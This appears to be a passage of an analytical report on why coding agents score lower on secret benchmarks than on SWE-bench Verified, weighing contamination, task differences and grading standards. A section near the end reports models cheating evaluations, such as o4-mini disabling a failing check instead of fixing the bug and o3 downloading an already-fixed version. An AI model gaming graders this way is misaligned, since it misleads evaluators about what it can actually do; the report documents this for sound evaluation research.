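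The drops don't measure inflation, because the two sets of tasks also differ in how carefully people vetted them. Software engineers checked every SWE-bench Verified task by hand, while Badertdinov and colleagues relied on automatic filters and concede that some of their tasks may be badly described or impossible. Their tasks also don't stay fresh. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes 860 published tasks in monthly batches, and developers can train later models on any of them.

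Chen and colleagues avoided having to find equally hard new tasks by disguising the old ones. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, and reordered and partly rewrote the code, but kept the bug and the tests the same. For example, a Django class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
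| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model ran on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is probably larger than it would have been on the full benchmark.

Disguising the code may make the tasks harder for reasons unrelated to memory, since "LedgerSuite" is a misleading name for a set of database queries. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model scored 17.27% with and without the disguise, and they conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder. But at such a low score, a handicap equal to the one on the old tasks would have lowered the result by only about 4 to 6 points, or roughly five tasks, which is not much more than chance variation. The drops in the table could therefore come partly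 from memory and partly from confusion caused by the disguise.

Even if the score drops on disguised tasks come entirely from memory, they are small compared with the gap in CAISI's results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which lost the least of the four models, dropped 6 points, a fifth of what V4 Pro lost between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. But it is a different model from V4 Pro, and it kept its score up partly by taking more than twice as many actions on the disguised tasks. Disguising the tasks also removes only the benefit of recognising the code. A model that was trained on thousands of similar repairs, or that its developers selected for its SWE-bench score, would still have an advantage on the disguised tasks.

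### What contamination predicts

If contamination causes a divergence, models should drop by different amounts, because developers use different training data and some models memorise more than others. CAISI's July results fit this. GPT-5.5 fell by 0.2 logits between the public and the secret benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each fell by about 1.5 (an approximation, because PortBench gives partial credit). Any suspicion this raises about GLM-5.2 applies equally to Opus 4.8, which was also among the three models that reproduced the most original code in *E2E-SWE*. Unequal drops also have other explanations, such as one model being particularly good at porting.

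Contamination should also help more on old tasks than on new ones, as with GPT-4 and the Codeforces problems. There is some evidence against this for SWE-bench. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper as finding no correlation between a task's difficulty and its date. That result comes from much earlier models, which solved few of the tasks, and may not hold for current ones.

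Finally, the advantage should be largest where the solution is easy to find in public code. *AgentSeal*, an auditing tool, searched for copies of the solutions to all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer, harder benchmark. It found text from 234 of them in other public repositories, but only 12 tasks directly matched its index of training-type data. Its makers stress that this doesn't prove any model memorised anything. An evaluator could compare models' scores on the 234 tasks and the other 497, but would have to allow for differences in difficulty, since popular projects get copied more and may be easier or harder to work on.

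When OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either better models or growing exposure to the tasks would produce such a rise. A corrected edition of the benchmark doesn't show which was responsible, because its public solutions are still older than the models it tests, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) acknowledges.

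Some developers now try to remove the effect of leaked tasks from their own scores. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Opus 4.7 and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores.

### Why contamination detectors fail, and what survives

Statistical detectors look for signs that a model trained on a benchmark, without needing the control. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of them on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, and the detectors gave the right answer in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%.

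One method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect benchmark with a reference set that the model has never seen. Models usually predict text from their training data better than other text, so the method measures how well the model predicts each text and tests whether it predicts the benchmark better overall. But easy or conventional text is also predictable. The developers of the open model OLMo 2 did not train it on the benchmarks MMLU or DROP. Yet when Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test portion as the reference, the method wrongly identified the training portion as training data at all three model sizes. The researchers suspect that the two portions differ in difficulty or style.

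The same problem affects any comparison of SWE-bench Verified with tasks from other projects, including the earlier study of file names. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that models in that study named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on the other tasks.

A second detector, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, trains a small model to write imitation text, so it doesn't need a reference set of unseen text. It then checks whether signs that the tested model has memorized the real text help to distinguish that text from the imitations. When the small model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its imitations were so poor that a simple classifier could spot most of them from the wording, and the signs of memorization added almost nothing. The detector was right in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 23 of 32 when the small model had nearly all the available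 data. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, fewer than the 2,000 documents in the weaker test.

The third, CoDeC, puts another example from the same benchmark in front of each text. This normally helps a model predict what follows, but it helps less if the model has already trained on the benchmark. CoDeC gave high scores both to material the models had trained on and to similar material they had not, so it could not show which tasks had leaked.

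None of this undermines OpenAI's evidence, because a model that recites a repair with its line numbers has seen it, and showing that doesn't depend on a comparison set. It doesn't undermine matched controls either. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases when Zarzecki and colleagues gave it an unseen reference set from the same source. But the detector would add little for an evaluator who has such a set for an agent benchmark, because they can run the model on it and compare the score with the public one.

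Zarzecki and colleagues still think CoDeC can be useful for finding outliers among many models on one benchmark, since any oddity in the tasks affects all the models. Outsiders could run this comparison on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, but not on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token of a given text, which outsiders cannot get for closed models. They therefore cannot use it to compare the Chinese models with the American ones, the comparison that matters most for CAISI's results. Zarzecki and colleagues consider an open record of the training data more reliable than any of the detectors for establishing whether a benchmark is clean, but only the developer can supply that record.

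## The case that the secret tasks are of a different kind

DeepSeek V4 Pro could have scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified even if it had seen none of the test tasks in training. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small repairs to Python projects, while PortBench requires writing whole programs in another language.

### Repairing a bug and porting a program

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the benchmark's tasks as bug fixes. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. The people who vetted the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. The real fixes change 5 lines on average in the quickest group and 14 in the next. The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers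 try four tasks from the quickest group, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Most of the work in such a repair is searching. The agent has to find the faulty function in a large codebase, understand the code around it and change a few lines without breaking anything else. The bug report describes the wrong behaviour and sometimes suggests a fix. The agent can run the project's existing tests to find out quickly if it has broken something.

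Porting addtime from Python to Rust involves almost no searching, but the agent has to write all the code. The new program must accept the same options, print the same totals and fail in the same way on bad input. Rust's compiler also rejects many programs whose Python equivalents would run, so the agent has to be fluent in a second language. The agent may get better feedback than on a repair, because if it can run the original program, it can compare the two versions on any input. CAISI has not said whether PortBench allows this.

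A small difference in reliability can also produce a much larger gap in scores on long jobs than on short ones. Suppose a job has k steps, an agent gets each step right with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is then r^k. Agents with r = 0.995 and r = 0.98 would score 98% and 90% on 5-step jobs, but 82% and 45% on 40-step jobs. The formula exaggerates the effect, because real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes and PortBench gives partial credit.

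*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced that benchmark, reports a similar pattern. All models did worse when a solution had to change more files, but the gap between strong and weak models widened sharply beyond three files. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still solved more than 10% of the problems that involved ten or more files, while the open models solved almost none. Only 20 to 30 problems were that large, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the problems were all public, so secrecy cannot explain the open models' poor results on them.

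### Private code in SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI divided SWE-bench Pro into three subsets:

| Subset | Tasks | Source of the code | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | scores only |

Across the benchmark, the reference solutions average 107 lines in four files. Deng and colleagues chose open-source projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, hoping the legal risk would deter commercial developers from training on them. The startups' code was never public.

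Every model with published scores on both the public and the commercial tasks did worse on the commercial ones:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.3 |

The public scores in this table come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. With a larger budget, Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public tasks, but most of the gap between that score and its 9.1% comes from the difference in budget.

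Scale has linked the drop both to the difficulty of the work and to the models not having seen the code before. In the paper, Deng and colleagues wrote that the low commercial scores show how hard enterprise codebases are to navigate. Scale AI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), presents the same drop as evidence that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of generalization.

Opus 4.1's fall from 22.7% to 17.8% cannot settle which is right, because the commercial tasks are both unseen and different. Startups write code for their own use, with their own conventions and documentation, and some codebases are simply harder than others. On the public subset, Deng and colleagues found projects where every model scored below 10% and others where some models exceeded 50%. Suppose that a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 12 points. The difference between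 an average over 11 projects and an average over 18 others would then have a standard error of

12 × √(1/11 + 1/18) ≈ 4.6 points.

Opus 4.1 fell by 4.9 points, so the choice of projects alone could have produced its drop. The public and commercial tasks may also have different faults. OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken, and outsiders cannot check the commercial ones.

*SWE-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about codebases, has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Models averaged 68.6 on twelve projects taken from SWE-bench and 65.0 on three from a newer collection, and the paper suggests that the newer projects may have leaked less. But among the older twelve alone, average scores ranged from 62.0 for pylint to 75.4 for flask. With that much variation, an average over three projects could easily be 3.6 points lower by chance.

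In a middle case, the model has never seen the solution to a task but knows the project well. Jarmak counts both exposure to the tasks and familiarity with a repository and its conventions among the things that a public-private gap measures. A model's knowledge of Django helps somebody who works on Django, so the public score is a fair guide for them, but it is too optimistic for a startup with its own code.

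Scale could separate some of these effects with its held-out subset, which Deng and colleagues designed to mirror the public one:

public − commercial = (public − held-out) + (held-out − commercial).

The first bracket would mainly show how far developers had tuned their models to the published tasks, and the second would show how much scores change when the code is private. The first would miss some leaks, because the real solutions to the held-out tasks are also in public repositories. However, Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, states that the company will not publish held-out results there.

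Newer models do much better on the commercial tasks. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, copied Scale's commercial leaderboard on 14 September 2026. The top four models all ran in the same scaffold on both subsets:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
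| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Each commercial score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the order of the lower three is uncertain. GPT-5.4 lost the most and Opus 4.6 the least. By contrast, in CAISI's comparison of SWE-bench Verified with PortBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost only 3 points and Opus 4.6 lost 19. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are different models, and developers may have been exposed to the two public benchmarks to different degrees. Even so, we would expect this reversal if the kind of work in the secret tasks matters more than their secrecy. The commercial leaderboard includes no Chinese models, so it can't be used to check DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 directly.

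### The lesson of ImageNetV2

Image recognition researchers faced the same puzzle in 2019. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had been the field's main benchmark for almost a decade, and many people suspected that models had become fitted to its test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, by copying the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired crowdworkers to check the labels under the original instructions.

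Every model did worse on the new images, most by 11 to 14 points. Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap, caused by years of tuning to the old test images; a distribution gap, caused by differences between the old and new images; and sampling error, which was at most about a point. They pointed out that one model's results cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Comparing many models can help, because later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had caused the drop, their gains on the old images should have shrunk on the new ones.

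Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. The best model on the old test scored 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new images, while AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test.

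The pattern is even more regular in logits. The ImageNet models in the paper's main table scored between 35% and 83% on the old test, and all of them fell by 0.5 to 0.6 logits. That is close to what the one-parameter formula predicts when every task becomes harder by the same amount. CAISI's results vary much more, with drops from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench ranging from 0.2 logits for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 for Opus 4.8. PortBench therefore cannot just be a harder version of SWE-bench Verified. If a difference in the tasks explains the results, porting must require abilities that the models have in different proportions.

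*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the way Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones, which left the new images harder. Recht and colleagues had measured each image's "selection frequency", the share of crowdworkers who agreed that it fitted its label, and chosen new images with the same frequencies as the old ones. But they had asked only about ten people per image, so each measurement was noisy.

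Engstrom and colleagues explain the resulting bias with two piles of coins, one fair and one rigged to always land heads. If you flip each coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time, their results so far will match those of the rigged coins, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails. Similarly, the candidate photographs were on average less clear than the originals, so a candidate with a high measured frequency was more likely to have been lucky than an original with the same measured frequency.

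Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurements with 40 people per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the original measurements had put the new images slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop.

The same bias can arise when an evaluator builds secret agent tasks to match public ones. Suppose a test agent solves each public task 90% of the time. A fifth of the new candidate tasks are just as easy, and the agent solves each of the rest half the time. The evaluator keeps only the candidates that the agent solves in all three of three runs. About 41% of the tasks kept will be the harder sort, and when the agent runs on them all again it will score 74%, 16 points below its public score. This gap arises without a leak or a deliberate change in difficulty. An evaluator can avoid the bias by measuring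 difficulty again, with new runs, after choosing the tasks.

### When secrecy makes no difference, or the wrong one

Scores can also hold up on secret tasks when the kind of work stays the same. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, tested agents on 41 types of electrical engineering problem, such as calculating a fault current or scheduling a small grid's generators. A public program creates fresh cases by redrawing the numbers in each problem from a secret random seed. Three agents attempted one public and one fresh case of each type:

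| Agent and model | Public | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.951 | 0.973 |

All three agents did slightly better on the fresh cases. One case in 41 is worth 0.024, so the differences amount to about one case per agent, and Trashchenkov does not claim that the fresh cases are easier. The scores are also so close to the maximum that a modest advantage from leaked answers would be hard to detect. The results do show that a model from DeepSeek's V4 family can handle unpublished tasks well when they closely resemble the public ones.

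Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, used a simulation to study what happens when the secret version of a benchmark rewards slightly different skills. The simulation has six AI companies, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Each company's model has a level in six skills, including reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each benchmark gives every skill a weight. If c is the list of a model's skill levels and w the list of weights, making the benchmark secret changes the score by

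c · (w_secret − w_public),

which means multiplying each skill level by the change in its weight and adding up the results.

Dave and colleagues studied the gap between benchmark scores and the satisfaction of simulated customers who needed the skills tested, not the gap between public and secret scores. Making all the benchmarks secret narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three was a clinical reasoning test that mostly rewarded knowledge. Its secret version gave more weight to general reasoning, at which the companies' models happened to be stronger, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to the customers. When the secret versions kept the public versions' weights, this consistent pattern disappeared. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and which gaps widened depended partly on the set of benchmarks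 they started with.

The formula can roughly reproduce CAISI's results with only two skills. Suppose one model rates 0.8 at both repairing and porting, and another rates 0.8 at repairing but 0.4 at porting. They would score 80% and 76% on a public benchmark that is nine-tenths repairing, and 80% and 44% on a secret suite that is nine-tenths porting. CAISI's figures for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 81% and 74% on the public benchmark, and 78% and 44% on the secret one.

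### What a difference in tasks should predict

That close match is no evidence for the explanation, because the skill ratings could take whatever values fit. Anyone can explain a surprising score by supposing that the secret tasks need a skill the model lacks. The explanation is useful only if it predicts results that nobody has seen yet.

If the scores differ because the secret tasks are of a different kind, a model should keep its public score on new tasks of the public kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, should score close to 74% on a new set of tasks properly matched to SWE-bench Verified. Nobody has built that set. The nearest evidence is that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score dropped fairly little when Chen and colleagues disguised existing tasks.

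The weakness should also appear on public tasks that resemble the secret ones. If GPT-5.5 is unusually good at porting, it should have a similar lead on a public porting benchmark. CAISI's hacking challenges are a partial substitute, since they are public and very different from bug repair. GPT-5.5 led there by a wide margin, followed by Opus 4.6, then GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were level. The pattern on PortBench is similar. This is evidence of a real difference in ability, but it does not rule out leaked tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The scores there would look the same if leaks had lifted the other three models nearly to GPT-5.5's level.

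If DeepSeek V4 Pro does worse on the secret tasks because they are longer, it should also trail GPT-5.5 on the longest public tasks. Outsiders could test this by running both models, but annotators estimated that fewer than 50 of SWE-bench Verified's tasks would take more than an hour. The difference between two scores on so few tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, so outsiders could detect only a large gap. Reweighting all the public tasks by several features at once would use more of the data.

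The strictest test would be for an evaluator to publish, before a run, the score it expects from each model and why. CAISI has published no such forecasts, but its May results can stand in for one. In May, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar public scores, and both scored in the low forties on PortBench. GLM-5.2 did much the same in July, as that pattern would suggest. Opus 4.8 did not fit the pattern, since it beat GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark but scored 17 points lower on PortBench. Anthropic may have improved its model's bug repair between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 without improving its porting, but this explanation was proposed after the results were known.

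## The case that the graders apply different standards

An agent could score lower on a secret suite than on a public benchmark even if both contain the same kind of work, because each has its own grader and its own rule for turning results into a percentage. Scores will be higher if any repair that passes the tests counts as a success than if an experienced programmer must judge the repair good enough to use.

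### How the scoring rule changes the score

Suppose an agent attempts ten programming tasks, each with ten hidden tests, and passes this many tests on each:

10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 3, 0

If an agent passes 70 of 100 tests but passes every test on only 40% of the tasks, it scores 70% on a suite that gives partial credit and 40% on one that counts a task only if all its tests pass.

The score also depends on whether the evaluator averages the attempts or takes the best one. Suppose the same ten attempts were two tries at each of five tasks, and only complete successes count. The average is still 40%. If the evaluator counts the better try at each task, the score is 80% if the four successes were on different tasks and 40% if they were on the same two. The difference grows with the number of tries. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries will succeed at least once in three tries about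 98% of the time, but Anthropic points out that it will succeed on all three only 42% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified uses all-or-nothing scoring, whereas PortBench gives partial credit and reports a maximum. Partial credit never scores the same attempts lower than all-or-nothing scoring does. If CAISI had counted only complete ports, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44% would almost certainly have been lower, and its 30-point drop would have been larger. The scoring rule therefore cannot explain the drop, but the tests themselves still might.

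Partial credit also makes the choice of tests more important. If six of the ten tests for a port of addtime checked blank lines in slightly different ways, an agent that missed that one behaviour would lose 60% of the credit. ProgramBench, a public benchmark from Meta, is similar to PortBench. An agent can run a command-line program but not read its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a reworked set of 50 such tasks, added controls against duplicate tests. Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench has duplicate tests.

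### Three causes of the same gap

Automatic tests are cheap to run and usually give the same result every time, but they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A human reviewer, or a language model with a written rubric, can accept that answer and can also mark down clumsy code that passes every test, but two reviewers may grade the same work differently.

A secret suite can therefore report a lower score because its grader rightly asks for more, because its grader is wrong, or because the public grader lets bad work through. The headline gap looks the same in each case, but the correction is different:

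| Cause | Example with addtime | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The secret grader is strict and right | It rejects a repair that leaves the same crash in a closely related command | Grade the public attempts to the same standard before comparing |
| The secret grader is strict and wrong | It rejects a repair for omitting a warning that nobody asked for | Fix or remove the test, which raises the secret score |
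| The public grader is lax | It accepts a repair that works only when the blank line comes last | Add tests, which lowers the public score |

### What maintainers would accept

The reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified are changes that maintainers accepted, or "merged", so the maintainers' judgment is a natural standard to compare with the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automatic tests. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

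The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which had already been merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict the reviewers were. For example, if the maintainers accepted a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

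Changing the grader can thus produce a gap nearly as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, even when the tasks and attempts stay the same. Some of METR's gap came from a higher standard, since maintainers rejected working code for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. But they also found changes that did not fix the bug or that broke other code, so the public tests were lax. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

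The models had one try and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. It expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) covered only 18 tasks, which required much larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

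PortBench uses hidden test cases and, as far as CAISI has disclosed, no human reviewers, so DeepSeek V4 Pro probably did not lose points for untidy code. Strict tests of the code's behaviour more plausibly lowered its score.

A stricter standard can also lower some models' scores more than others'. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has maintainers write the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more of these criteria than an earlier version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 45.5% on 2.0, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 43.9% to 19.3%. The gap between them grew from 11 points to 26. Cognition also made the tasks larger, so nobody can tell how much of that growth came from the stricter grading.

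### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI checked all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro for faults. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, AI agents opened each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times for each task before a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task, and the total came to 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It found four main kinds of fault:

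| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They demand details of the code that the prompt never specified | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little, so an incomplete solution passes | Raises them |
| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Lowers them |

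In one task, the agent must write a function that prints entries from a table of contents. The prompt specifies the output down to the spacing, and its examples begin with one space. The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the share at 4.1%. The true share could be higher than either figure, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed more closely. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which may make it better at finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work.

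Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model score that OpenAI reports on the 731 tasks is 80.3%, or 587 tasks passed. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Low-coverage tests can account for about 30 of those. The other 26 or more had faults that should make a good solution fail. By the engineers' figures, at least 36 had such faults.

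One task in SWE-bench Verified, a repair to the Python tool pylint, has tests that import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A correct repair that uses another name fails before the tests check what it does. A model might pass such a task by guessing what the tests require, or by remembering the original solution, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's edit_only parameter in another task. In its earlier audit of the benchmark, OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the tasks in training were more likely to pass. A faulty grader can therefore increase the advantage a model gets from contamination.

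### When a strict grader is wrong

Nobody disputes that a test is wrong if it contradicts the prompt, but unstated requirements are harder to judge. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests require something the agent could not reasonably have inferred. Cognition deliberately tests for things that the prompt does not mention but a careful programmer would notice, such as the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code. Both approaches depend on what an agent can reasonably infer, and reviewers will disagree about that.

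The number of tasks that need repair also depends on the definition of a broken task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the original tasks, or 66%, more than twice the share that OpenAI considers broken. It also counted faults in the task environment and instructions that leaked the tests. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review and checked each repair by having someone solve the task again without seeing the reference solution.

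*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a useful standard of proof. To show that a test was unfair, the paper's auditors had to produce a different repair and run the tests to show that it failed, though someone still had to judge whether that repair was reasonable. To show that a test was lax, they needed a case that exposed a fault in a repair the tests had accepted. CAISI could apply this standard to PortBench and publish the number of valid ports its tests rejected, without revealing any tasks.

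METR's study suggests that wrongful rejection may be less common than OpenAI's audits imply. The maintainers in the study also reviewed attempts at 27 bug reports that the tests had rejected, and found a valid repair for only one report. But with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR did not choose them at random. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that its model o3 often failed, which probably have more bad tests.

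Errors of this kind can be very large. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. Among other faults, the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because Anthropic changed the grader and the scaffold together, the scores don't show how much of the 53-point gain came from each.

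### Lax public tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked instead for tests that were too lenient. They wrote plausible but incorrect repairs for SWE-bench Verified, then added tests to catch them. They also added tests for parts of the code that the existing tests missed. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing repairs from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. These figures depend on the new tests not being too strict themselves.

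Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. An evaluator with a secret suite could not publish the hidden requirements without giving away the tasks, but could publish audit results and a second score.

### Agents that cheat the grader

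An agent can also get past a grader by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's records of past tests for two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example by looking it up online. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a weakness in the scoring without doing the intended work. Language models searched the records using a list of known tricks for each benchmark, and people checked every successful case. These are the shares of all attempts that succeeded by cheating:

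| Benchmark | Solution contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (public hacking challenges) | 0.3% | none reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's non-public version) | none reported | 4.8% |

All the rates are lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. On CVE-Bench, models had to crash a server by exploiting a particular security flaw, but some flooded it with data instead.

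Cheating at these rates would change a SWE-bench Verified score by a fraction of a point. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency was also moving its coding tests fully offline, where agents cannot look up a fix. The highest rate was on a benchmark with private tasks, so keeping tasks secret does not prevent agents from gaming the grader. Successful cheating on a secret suite would raise its score and hide part of any gap between it and the public benchmark.

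The review covered models up to GPT-5, and cheating has since become a bigger problem for evaluators. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The British institute AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. Two evaluators who treat cheating differently could therefore disagree widely about one model and hardly at all about another.

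### What different standards should predict

If a faulty grader causes a low score, failures should cluster in particular tasks, and strong models should fail those tasks about as often as weak ones, because greater skill does not help an agent guess an unstated requirement such as a second space. Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken when a leading model fails it on every one of many tries. Loopholes can cluster too, as CAISI found when several models exploited the same few of CVE-Bench's 15 tasks. Solve rates for individual tasks would help reveal such clusters, but someone would still have to rule out that the tasks are simply hard.

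The prediction has exceptions. Anthropic reports that the instructions for some of METR's tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. When a grader is strict but correct, weaker models should fail more often, as they did on FrontierCode 2.0.

CAISI's averages for PortBench limit how much a faulty grader can explain. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%, so at most about 20% of the available credit can be impossible to earn. If CAISI removed that much, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score would rise to about

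43.8 / 0.801 ≈ 55%.

If DeepSeek V4 Pro lost the same share of its successes as the agents Yu and colleagues examined, its public score would fall from 74% to about 59%. If both corrections applied in full, only about 4 points of the 30-point drop would remain.

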